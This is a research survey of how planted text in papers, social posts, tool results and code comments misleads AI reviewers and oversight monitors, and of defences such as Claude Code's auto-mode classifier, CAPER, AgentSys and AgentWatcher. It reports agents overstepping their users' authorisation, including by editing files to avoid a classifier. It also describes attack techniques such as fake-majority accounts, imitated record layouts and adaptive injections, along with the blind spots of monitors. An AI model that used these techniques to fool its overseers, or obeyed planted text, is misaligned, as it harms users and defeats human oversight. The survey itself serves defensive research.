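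The formal definition of an AI judge helps to explain the attack. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write it as

*R* = *P*(*X*, *C*)

where *X* is the material to be judged, *C* is the context of the evaluation, including the instructions and criteria, and *R* is the resulting score, ranking or choice. The authors of a paper control *X* and the conference controls *C*. A hidden instruction works if the model treats a piece of *X* as though it belonged to *C*, which can happen because both arrive in one stream of tokens.

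Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 publications on AI judges and kept 45 that bear on security. They found that earlier surveys had covered the security of AI judges only briefly. Their oddly strict rule for preprints required at least one author with more than 5,000 citations, which excludes much recent work by younger researchers in a field where most work appears as preprints.

Two experiments measured what hidden instructions do to reviews. In 2024, before the Nikkei story, Ye and colleagues found that hidden text in a manuscript raised the ratings from AI reviewers and made them agree less with human ones. In their simulation of a conference, manipulating 5% of the reviews could make 12% of the papers lose their place in the top 30%. Places near the top are limited, so an inflated score for one paper pushes down another whose authors did nothing wrong and whose review is unchanged.

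In 2025, Keuper generated about 1,000 AI reviews of papers from a leading machine-learning conference. Very simple hidden instructions raised the rate of recommended acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models already recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without manipulation, so the instructions could raise their rates by at most 5 percentage points. Like the code reviewers that flagged vulnerable and repaired functions alike, these models did little to distinguish good work from bad even before they were manipulated. The risk is greater where a model's scores separate good papers from bad, or where a human reviewer uses its list of weaknesses as a starting point.

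The organisers of ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, declared in 2025 that hiding instructions in a submission to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. For the 2026 conference, they hid their own instructions in the submitted papers to catch reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to. The instructions would make a model include certain phrases in its review. The organisers caught about 500 reviewers this way and rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

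This is the best field evidence that hidden text in a document reaches AI reviewers and changes what they write, because it involved real reviewers using whatever tools they liked. It can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many forbidden AI reviews lacked the phrases. Getting an AI to add a harmless phrase to a review is also easier than getting it to reverse its judgment, and a reviewer who reads the draft before submitting it is more likely to notice a recommendation to accept a poor paper than the phrase.

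There is much less research on shared working documents, such as the contractors' list in the property company's folder. Findings about papers may not apply to them, because several people edit a shared document over months and the model may not know who wrote which line. The peer-review experiments tested commands and inflated praise, so they offer little guidance on a heated but honest-looking complaint about an invoice.

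### How popularity steers an overseer

A company might use a model to summarise what people are posting about its products, or to pick out posts for human moderators. On a social network, outsiders supply both the posts and the signs of which posts matter. Votes and endorsements apply to a single post, but a follower count applies to the author, much like the expert's name in the code review tests, and affects how readers judge everything the author writes. Repeated posts from different accounts look like independent reports of the same event.

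These signs can affect an overseer at two points. The first is before the model reads anything, when the network or the operator's own program uses them to decide what to pass on. Suppose a network receives 2,000 posts a day and the overseer gets the 50 with the most votes, which usually have between 40 and 200 each. Somebody with 41 accounts can put a post on the list and push off the one in fiftieth place. With 201 accounts all voting for the same 50 posts, they can fill the whole list. The model may then correctly judge every post it receives and still miss the day's only serious warning.

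Moltbook shows how easy those accounts can be to create. It opened in January 2026 as a forum, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people are supposed only to watch. In February the security company Wiz reported that anyone could read private data in the site's database and change posts. The site did not check whether an account was an AI. The database listed about 1.5 million agents belonging to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. At that average, three owners would have had enough accounts to fill the list in the example.

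Moltbook's operators closed the database after Wiz contacted them. But it was normal on the site for one person to own many accounts, and an agent or overseer reading it had no way to tell 88 independent votes from 88 votes by one person's accounts.

Votes can also attract more votes. In an experiment on a news site in 2013, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments a single artificial upvote, and those comments ended with scores 25% higher on average. The voters were people, so the effect may differ in size for agents.

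The second point is the model's own judgment. It may read the vote count, or twenty similar posts, as evidence. That is reasonable if the accounts are independent. Take an overseer that gives a report a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9, and suppose that each independent confirmation multiplies the odds by 1.2. Then

odds after *n* confirmations = (1/9) × 1.2ⁿ

Twenty confirmations multiply the odds by about 38 and raise the probability to 81%. If one person runs all twenty accounts, their posts count as only one confirmation, and the probability should be 12%. The posts can be word for word the same in both cases, so the overseer can't tell from the text who controls the accounts. A group of accounts can bury a true report in the same way, by posting twenty replies that call it a false alarm.

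Experiments suggest that models give weight to fake majorities. In 2023, Koo and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two answers and added an invented claim that 85% of people preferred one of them. Most of the models leaned strongly towards that answer. Judging answers is close to an overseer's task, but the claim was part of the request, and the models are now several generations old. A vote count on a web page could have a smaller effect, because it is more like a comment inside submitted code, which moved code reviewers' verdicts much less.

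Research on live networks has concentrated on agents. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian laboratory, found prompt injections in 506 Moltbook posts, about 2.6% of their sample. Those posts were attempts to make other agents do something, and the count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed or what an overseer reading the same posts would have reported. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats networks like this as open environments, in which agents meet on public infrastructure without any central authority. It is also mainly about agents, but it notes that the controls move beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys the system, and this applies directly to overseers. A company that monitors Moltbook, for example, can't decide who may open an account there.

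Agreement between sources can also protect a model. In *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of attacks on agents, one email asked for a change to some settings. The agent compared the new values with five files on its own machine, found that the files agreed with one another but not with the email, and flagged the message as likely fraud. When the researchers planted a file that supported the email's request, the attack still failed. *ClawSafety* concludes that this comparison is the agent's main defence against malicious email. It works because an outsider can't easily write to most of the files. On a social network, an outsider can write to every source the model would compare, so trusting the majority would favour whoever has the most accounts.

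## What should an overseer be allowed to read?

An outsider can't steer an overseer with text that never reaches it. The record of an agent's run contains the user's messages, the agent's own writing, its tool calls and the tool results. Planted content usually arrives in the tool results, but so do facts that an overseer may need. The table applies four choices of what the overseer reads to the property company case, in which the agent opened a folder to anyone with the link and a contractor had planted a complaint about an invoice.

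| The overseer reads | What it sees in the folder case | How outside text can still reach it | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | The request, the agent's messages, the calls and the complaint | Directly | Only facts outside the record |
| Everything except tool results | The request, the agent's messages and the calls | The agent repeats it in a message or a call | Whether the agent describes the results accurately |
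| User messages and actions | The request for a schedule and the call that opened the folder | The agent copies it into a call | Where a name or address came from |
| Actions alone | The call that opened the folder | The agent copies it into a call | Whether the manager asked for the change |

The second choice protects less than it seems to, because agents often summarise what they have just read. If the agent remarks that a contractor may have forged an invoice, the complaint still reaches the overseer in the agent's words.

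### How auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of the third choice. Anthropic built one check on what the agent reads and another on what it does. The first is a probe that scans each tool result before the agent receives it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the agent still receives it, but the probe adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to what the user asked for.

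The second check is the classifier that approves or blocks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. The agent can read and search files without going through the classifier. It can also edit files inside the project without this check, on the reasoning that the user can review those edits later.

Before the classifier runs, the program removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its tool calls and all the tool results. That leaves the user's messages and the part of each call that the computer will execute. In the first stage, the classifier is instructed to block if in doubt and gives a one-word answer. If it blocks the action, a second stage reads the same input and reasons about it before deciding. If the second stage also blocks it, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the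 agent and asks the user.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because hostile text enters through them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent obeys. The classifier doesn't need to see the file to catch this, because the user didn't ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

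### How well the classifier performs

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
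| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only cancel alarms from the first. It cancels about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions, so the classifier flags fewer actions and is also much better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

The 17% figure comes from nine misses in 52 cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The true rate could also be higher because the 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, which leaves out any that nobody noticed. In later tests, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, and that none of an outside company's prompt injections succeeded against it.

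In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. In one example, the user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Attempts to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

### More text or less

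Anthropic also varied how much text the classifier read. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse on the overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic's explanation is that a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to present its actions favourably.

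Anthropic published no numbers for these variants, and with only 52 cases, differences would have to be large to mean much. The longer version added the agent's messages and the tool results at once, so the comparison can't show which of them made the classifier worse, or how a classifier would do with the agent's messages but no tool results. The test cases also involved an agent overstepping on its own, without an attacker. They suggest that a short input helps even then, but they don't measure how well it protects against planted content.

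OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice for its programming agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of the dangerous actions in synthetic prompt injection cases. The 90.3% can't be compared directly with the 83% that auto mode caught, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and its reviewer sees only actions that need to leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without approval.

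The 99.3% figure also measures how often the reviewer stops a harmful action, not how often text written for the reviewer changes its verdict. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Neither company has published a comparison of the same reviewer's verdicts on the same actions with and without outsiders' text, so anyone choosing between the two designs has to rely more on argument than on measurement.

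### The cost of leaving out tool results

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computer cluster. The agent looks up the list of jobs and cancels job abc123. The classifier receives the request and the command but not the list, so it can't determine whether the job belongs to the user or somebody else, or whether it exists. An email address raises the same problem, since the agent could have found it in the user's contacts or in a stranger's document. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injection.

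An overseer may make many errors when the right and wrong targets look alike. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running in auto mode on 128 requests with deliberately vague targets. Some asked the agent to cancel old jobs on a cluster where other people had jobs with similar names. The classifier judged 160 of the agent's attempted changes. It missed 64 of the 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 safe ones (31.9%).

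Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their cases to be hard. The classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions in those cases and 32% of the safe ones, so overall it didn't distinguish between them. You would expect this if the deciding facts were in tool results that the classifier never saw. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because some requests included a ticket number that also appeared in the names of the right jobs. The researchers tested auto mode as it was, so they can't say whether tool results would have helped.

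Another 93 changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files inside the project, and 51 of these were unsafe. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the list of files directly. An overseer's input depends on both which actions the program sends it and how much of the record it receives.

### Facts in place of outsiders' text

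An operator can give the overseer some of the missing facts without the outsider's words, for example by recording provenance, meaning who wrote a piece of text and how it reached the model. An ordinary program could search the tool results for each name in a command and label that name. It might label abc123 as a job that the cluster lists as owned by the current user, and an email address as one that appears only in a document that outside contractors can edit. Planted text can't persuade such a program, because the program doesn't interpret what it reads.

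Wen and colleagues describe two earlier systems, F-Secure and RTBAS, that carry labels of this kind along with the data and block sensitive actions triggered by outside text. But a simple search for a value's origin fails if the agent rewrites the value, for example by turning a name into an email address. Even an accurate label shows only where a value came from, not whether it is right.

Anthropic has since strengthened its classifier, mainly by giving it more facts of this sort, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would destroy unsaved work. It made the changes after a two-week trial in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real programming sessions. Across all the attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but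 missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic also added rules about handling data, so the new facts may not explain the whole improvement.

The user still has to supply some facts. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the agent runs a command to check whether a repository is public, the classifier receives the command but not its output. The user can instead say in a message whether the repository is public.

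According to the documentation, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project can include. Anyone who can change a project's copy, including an outsider, can therefore put text in front of both the agent and its overseer. Anthropic closed a similar route by ignoring auto mode settings stored in the project's folder, because a repository could otherwise include its own exceptions to the rules. An operator who limits what an overseer reads also needs to know who can write to each remaining source.

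### Watching what a command does

Some facts don't appear in the record until a command runs. For example, a command that runs a project's own cleanup script looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CAPER that runs each command in an isolated container and records which files it changes and which connections it attempts. An approver, also a language model, then reads a short report of these effects. If the approver blocks the command, CAPER restores the container to its earlier state.

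Wu and colleagues tested the approver on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command but a tool with no hidden effects. They varied how much of the conversation the approver read, and whether it also read the report.

| The approver reads | Tasks ending in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
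| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and report | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full conversation and report | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, giving the approver more text made it stricter, so it let less harm through but blocked more of the harmless twins. The report reduced both kinds of error. Asking the same model to predict a command's effects didn't work nearly as well. Harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins because a prediction left it uncertain.

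With the report, reading the full conversation seems to have slightly increased harm, from one task to eight. Wu and colleagues ran each task only once, so this is weak evidence. The tasks also favoured an approver that ignores the user, because hardly any request would justify secretly destroying a protected file. But to judge whether a user wanted to cancel a particular job, the approver needs the user's words.

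Auto mode did poorly on these tasks, as any overseer that reads only the request and the command would. Harm occurred in 62.7% of them, compared with 6.9% when CAPER replaced auto mode's classifier.

When a program sends data or prints something, CAPER's report also lists the files the program read beforehand. In one case, the approver blocked a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies but read a file of passwords and then tried to connect to the internet.

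The report isn't completely safe from planted content. For example, it quotes changed lines from small text files, and an attacker could write those lines for the approver to read. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't test an attacker who tried it.

### Isolated summaries

Sometimes an agent needs facts that exist only in an outsider's text, such as a contractor's new phone number. AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, handles this by keeping the text away from the main agent. Before using a tool, the main agent lists the information it wants, such as a name and a phone number, and the type of each item. A separate worker model then reads the tool result and fills in the list, and the main agent receives only the completed list.

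The main agent chooses the fields before anyone reads the text, so a planted passage can't add one. In the folder case, the main agent would have asked for names, phone numbers and dates, and there would have been no field for the complaint about the invoice.

The worker sometimes needs other tools to fill in the list. Before it can use a tool that could change something, such as one that sends messages, an overseer called the validator has to approve the call. The validator reads the user's request and the calls so far, including the fields each call was meant to fill, but never a tool result. If it refuses, another model strips the tool result of anything that looks like an instruction, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

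Wen and colleagues tested versions of the system on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini.

| | Injections that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.7% | 63.5% |
| Validator and deletion, no isolation | 8.6% | 62.5% |
| Isolation alone | 2.2% | 56.1% |
| Full AgentSys | 0.8% | 64.4% |

Isolation provided most of the protection against injections, and the other parts let the agent complete tasks it would have failed with isolation alone. These figures describe the agent's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence about overseers. Still, an overseer could get its missing facts the same way, by having a worker look up abc123 and return the owner's name.

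How much protection this gives depends on the type of field. A yes-or-no field for whether the job belongs to the user can't hold a persuasive message, but a text field for the owner's name could hold several sentences. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that text fields can still carry an attacker's words. Their program checks only that the worker's reply is in a valid format, not that it sticks to the chosen fields.

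Even the narrowest field can contain false information. If an outsider edits the list of jobs to put the user's name beside somebody else's job, an honest worker will report that the job belongs to the user. Isolation keeps out the outsider's arguments, but somebody still has to decide which sources to believe.

### Should a scanner remove comments?

An overseer that judges outsiders' submissions has to read some of what they wrote, but if the submission is code, the overseer can leave out the comments. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) recommends this as a simple and highly effective defence, but Thornton advises against it.

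Cloudflare's advice comes from its experiment with false safety notices in malicious scripts, which did not test the scripts with their comments removed. Suppose that removing the notices would return each model to its score on the original script. With 20 notices, two of the seven models caught fewer scripts than before, one caught the same number and four caught more, while the average fell from 68% to 67%. Removing the notices would restore the score of the model that had dropped from 90% to 67%, but it would also remove a clue that had made other models suspicious. With 1,000 notices the average was 75%, so removing them would lower it by about 7 points.

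Thornton did test removal, on four models reviewing programs with deceptive comments.

| | Detection with deceptive comments | Detection after removing comments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 96% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 93% | 89% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 92% | 91% |

Thornton's conclusion that weaker models lose useful context when the comments are removed rests mostly on DeepSeek's four-point drop, which only returned it to its score on bare code. The deceptive comments had changed six of DeepSeek's 100 verdicts, five of them for the better, and that difference was not statistically significant in Thornton's own test.

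The gains for the two stronger models are also doubtful. The percentages after comments were removed fit about 290 reviews per model, compared with about 100 before, so some programs must count more than once. The repeats probably include the first 30 programs, and counting those again would raise the scores because both models found every flaw in them when the code had no comments. The best reason to keep comments is that honest ones help a reviewer, but neither study measures how much.

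Thornton got better results from two alternatives. One was to review each program twice, with and without comments, and accept any flaw that either review found. This detected 96.1% of the flaws overall, but a second review can only add alarms, and the test included no harmless programs to show how many would be false. The other was to give the model a static analysis tool's findings, which raised detection to 96.9%. This method had an advantage because Thornton had confirmed beforehand that such tools could find the flaw in every program.

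The best choice probably depends on who writes the code. A malware scanner has little reason to trust comments, so it can remove them from the copy the model reads. A simple program can report how many were addressed to AI reviewers, so that this possible sign of manipulation isn't lost. A team that mostly reviews its own members' code loses more by removing comments, and for its most sensitive code it may prefer to run two reviews, one with comments and one without. If the verdicts differ, a person can look for the comment responsible.

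### Should the overseer read the agent's reasoning?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer could read it. Anthropic doesn't show this reasoning to the overseer in auto mode but sees a use for it elsewhere. A check on actions can catch a model whose reasoning hides its bad intentions, while a separate monitor that reads the reasoning might catch one whose actions look innocent. Planted content complicates this because an agent that encounters an injection often discusses it in its reasoning, whether or not it obeys.

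Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, studied when an agent decides to follow an injection. They replayed AgentDojo runs up to the step where the agent first read the planted instruction, then let it continue from that same point several times. If it always obeys from some starting points and never from others, the injection and its surroundings have settled the outcome by the time the agent reads them. If it sometimes obeys and sometimes refuses from the same point, it decides later. They measured this as

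*V* = variance of *p*(*s*) across starting points / (*y*(1 − *y*))

where *p*(*s*) is the share of runs from starting point *s* that obey and *y* is the share that obey overall. *V* is 1 when the starting point settles everything and 0 when it makes no difference.

For Qwen3-8B, a small model that can work with or without written reasoning, *V* was 0.91 without reasoning and 0.62 with it. So when the model reasons, more of the decision happens after it has read the injection. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B obeyed the injection less often (32% of runs, down from 42%), but Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed more often (80%, up from 62%).

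Jia and colleagues tracked how the agent's decision formed by cutting its reasoning off partway and having it continue four times from each cut. They did this only for starting points where the agent sometimes obeyed the injection and sometimes refused. In the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning resolved 36% of the uncertainty that remained after the agent had read the injection, and the first 70% resolved 62%.

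The continuations also show the best score a monitor could get. If all four obey, for example, the decision has almost certainly formed, and a perfect reader should be able to tell. Jia and colleagues scored monitors by AUC but compared only runs from the same starting point, so a monitor got no credit for recognising a dangerous situation. In the banking tasks, the best achievable score after 30% of the reasoning was about 0.78. Two weak monitors, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v4-flash without reasoning, scored 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as guessing.

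The stronger monitors, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-v4-flash with reasoning, did much better. They fell clearly short of the best achievable score in only 3 of 18 comparisons, while the weak monitors did so in all 15 of theirs. The researchers added the strong monitors after seeing the weak ones fail, so this part of the study is exploratory. They also told all the monitors what the planted instruction was, an advantage a real overseer wouldn't have.

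### Noticing an injection and obeying it

Early reasoning mostly shows whether the agent has noticed the injection. In the banking tasks where the outcome varied, Jia and colleagues found that the agent discussed the injection early in most of the runs where it obeyed, but also in nearly half of those where it refused.

A monitor that treats such discussion as a warning sign would therefore flag many harmless runs. Suppose 100 runs come across an injection and 20 obey it, and that 70% of the runs that obey and 45% of those that refuse discuss it early. The monitor would flag 50 runs, of which 36 are harmless, and miss six of the 20 harmful ones. Someone with time to read only ten of the flagged runs would spend most of that time on harmless ones.

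The missed runs can be the most serious. In one banking run, the planted instruction was to change the account's password. Halfway through, the agent's reasoning was about finding last month's bill and whether the user's message was a test. It hadn't mentioned a password or the planted text. The agent then changed the password, and so did all four continuations from the halfway point. Every monitor that read the reasoning, including the strong ones, gave the run a score near zero.

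An outsider could exploit this without getting any agent to obey. A clumsy injection in a popular document could make many agents discuss it before refusing, which would fill the queue with harmless runs while a subtler attack went ahead elsewhere. Jia and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from their findings if the monitor reacts to the discussion itself.

Actions were a more reliable guide than reasoning. Jia and colleagues also built a monitor that judges only the tool calls the agent makes in the four continuations. With GPT-5 as the judge, it never fell clearly short of the best achievable score, even without being given the planted instruction. GPT-4o did badly as the judge because it couldn't tell planted actions from requested ones. This monitor takes a lot of computation because the agent has to continue several times at every check, and the continuations may need a safe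 copy of the agent's environment to run in.

When the judge waited for the agent's real tool call, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A monitor that needs to give early warning can't wait that long, but a classifier like auto mode's can, because it checks each call before the call runs. It therefore has much less to gain from reading the reasoning.

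## Can an overseer read planted content safely?

An email filter must read the email, and a code reviewer must read the contributor's code. The operator can't withhold that text, so the aim is to limit its effect on the verdict. The leading models now resist most planted instructions. They are easier to sway with false claims, fake sources and emotional language, but most defences target only instructions.

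### Telling the model to ignore it

The simplest defence is a sentence in the overseer's instructions telling it to ignore anything in the material about how to judge it. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) gave every judge such an instruction. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, and Subramanian planted a note to the evaluator in the worse one. Some of the judges were decision models, which give a probability for each possible answer to a set question and write no text.

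| Judge | Correct verdicts that the note reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% each |
| The five most resistant decision models | 0–4.7% |
| The other nine decision models | 17–49% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model | 77% |

Subramanian didn't run the judges without the instruction, so the leading models' resistance may come from training rather than from the instruction. The instruction clearly wasn't enough to protect Qwen3.5-4B.

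It also covers only text about grading. Warnings did little against the reputation and framing cues in Shahriar and colleagues' code reviews, which contained no order the models could refuse. Subramanian similarly found that fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every text-writing judge, including Opus. Giving the better answer an angry, fearful or sad tone, without changing its substance, changed 58% to 91% of those judges' verdicts. Some of those changes may not be errors, because a judge may fairly prefer a calm answer.

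### Marking text as data

An operator can wrap outside text in markers and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. *RAISED* (2026) describes this method and another that repeats the user's task after every tool result. Neither requires training the model, and an overseer's operator can combine them by marking the material and putting the review question after it.

Markers separate instructions from data, but the data mixes facts that a system recorded with words that a stranger wrote. In an email record, the mail service fills in the sender's address and the sender writes the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted text that imitates the layout of such records, so that a model mistakes part of the body for something the mail service recorded. Against an agent running on GPT-5.2, these imitations succeeded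 49% of the time, compared with 0.2% for ordinary planted instructions.

False data that misleads an agent can also mislead its overseer. Choi and colleagues tested an overseer that reads the whole record and judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It flagged 14 of 108 attacks and gave the right reason for only one. The agent was still doing the user's task, but with false data, and the overseer was reading the same data.

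Adding a random code to the name of each genuine field makes the layout harder to imitate. This cut the attacks' success rate from 49% to 29%, while the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 87% to 83%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as to calculate a total. Stripping brackets and quotation marks from outsiders' text stopped nearly all the attacks on one common data format, but it also removed parts of web addresses and file paths that the models needed. Their accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 81–85% to 68–72%.

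### Screening the text first

A detector is a small classifier that scans outside text for planted instructions before another model reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compares 15 detectors on three benchmarks. Two are sets of agents' tool results, and the third, BIPIA, plants instructions in emails, tables and code advice. The middle columns show recall when each detector is set to flag 1% of harmless items.

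| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the normal setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95% | 2% | 53% | 30% |
| Prismor | 4% | 72% | 15% | 6.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10% | 69% | 58% | 0.6% |
| Horizon-Labs | 38% | 82% | 100% | 0% |

The detectors did well on text that resembled their training data. For example, PIGuard's training set contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on an operator's own material.

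False alarms also add up over a task. PIGuard flagged 30% of harmless AgentDojo results but would have blocked 60% of the tasks, because one flagged result is enough to stop a task. If the operator drops flagged results instead, the overseer may lose evidence it needs.

Liu used fixed attacks, which make detectors look better than they are. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), the success rate of attacks on an agent protected by PIGuard rose from 0% to 28% once the attacker could revise the text after each failure. The same problem affects tests of the models themselves. Fewer than 1% of the attacks from a public contest succeed against some recent models, but Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that a stronger automated attacker could still defeat models with good scores.

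### AgentWatcher

Detectors tend to get worse as the text gets longer, and they rarely give reasons. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix both problems by first finding the passages that influenced an agent's action and then having a second model apply written rules to them.

When the agent is about to act, a small language model reads the user's request, the outside text so far and the proposed action. For each token of outside text, the program takes the attention weight that the action's tokens give it, averaged over all heads and layers. Call this average *a*ᵢ for token *i*. Single tokens give noisy readings, so the program scores windows of ten:

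*S*(*i*) = (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *a*ᵢ₊₉) / 10

The method takes the highest-scoring window and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it, so an instruction is less likely to be cut in half. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap. The second model reads only about 630 tokens, however long the record is.

That model also receives a summary of the user's task, the agent's action and the rules. Ten rules define what counts as an injection, including orders to the agent, requests for secrets and fake system messages. The sixth covers text that explicitly calls attention to particular information. Other rules make exceptions for instructions that the task requires and for content from a source that the user named. The model gives a short explanation, answers yes or no, and copies out any text it flags.

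Wang and colleagues report how many attacks succeeded and how many tasks the agent completed, but not recall or false positive rates. On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 22% to 1% or less, so it stopped at least 95% of the attacks that would have worked. This doesn't measure how many it detected of the attacks that would have failed anyway. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it, but that difference reflects only the false alarms that made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have finished.

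It can be hard to judge whether a request is an injection, as one of AgentWatcher's false alarms shows. An agent buying a pencil set came across an email in which an acquaintance asked the user to buy a light bulb and supplied a password to pay for it. AgentWatcher classified the request as an injection. Wang and colleagues accept that such a request can be genuine, and that the model can't determine whether it is without information about how far to trust the sender.

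The rules seem to provide most of the protection. On AgentDojo, the second model stopped attacks just as well when it read everything as when it read only selected passages, although on long code files the selected passages cut the success rate of one type of attack from 10% to 3%. Each check takes about 8.2 seconds on a powerful graphics chip, or about five and a half minutes for a run of 40 actions, so Wang and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions.

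They also tested AgentWatcher on a code completion task against attackers who adapted to it. Two automated searches, which revised the attack text using the agent's and the checker's responses, succeeded 6% and 8% of the time, compared with 55% and 60% against an undefended model. Four handwritten messages aimed at the checker succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. Attacks that were not adapted to AgentWatcher succeeded 2% to 3% of the time, so adapting helped only a little. However, the searches were simpler than Kurakin and colleagues' attacker, and the test covered only one kind of task.

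AgentWatcher would probably miss the contractor's complaint in the folder case. It looks for text that influenced the agent's action, and the complaint didn't influence the agent's decision to open the folder. Even if AgentWatcher selected the complaint, it might not flag it, because the complaint contains no explicit request for attention and comes from a document that the manager told the agent to read. The monitor that writes the manager's report would still read the complaint. An operator could use the same method to trace which passages shaped that report, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

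### Asking narrow questions

A monitor that has to report anything worrying may well choose to report the invoice. It has less discretion if the operator asks whether the agent changed who can open a file and whether the user requested that change, because the complaint doesn't affect either answer.

Subramanian tested a version of this idea. Each judge answered six general yes-or-no questions about an answer, such as whether it was correct, and three to six questions written for the task. On one benchmark, this raised the accuracy of four weaker decision models by 8 to 17 points but did little for the strongest ones.

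The questions also reduced the effect of the planted note on eight of the nine vulnerable decision models. But they made some models easier to fool. One model that had completely resisted the note became more vulnerable to text posing as a system message, which reversed 22% of its correct verdicts, up from 5%. In a tiny model outside the main comparison, the note's success rate rose from 23% to 42%. An operator should test the questions on the model that will answer them.

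Narrow questions find only the problems somebody thought to ask about, so the operator can also include an open question. Its answer should go in a separate part of the report so that an alarming distraction can't push the other answers down the page. The questions should come from the user's request and the operator's rules, because if a model writes them after reading the outsider's text, planted content could influence what it asks.

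### Reading in parts

Splitting a long document into parts that are read separately confines the effect of planted text to the part that contains it, so a thousand lines of padding in one part can't dilute the evidence in another.

Every extra part is another chance for a false alarm, however. If an overseer reads *k* parts separately, each with false positive rate *f*, and its errors are independent, then

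false positive rate for the whole item = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If an item is split into 20 parts and the overseer flags 1% of harmless parts, it flags 18% of harmless items. To keep that 18% down to 5%, it can flag only about 0.26% of harmless parts. The overseer from the first section caught 80% of harmful items with a *d*′ of 2.49. If its *d*′ on each part is the same, it now catches only about 38% of harmful parts. To get back to 80%, its *d*′ on each part would have to reach about 3.6, so splitting helps only if the overseer discriminates much better on shorter text.

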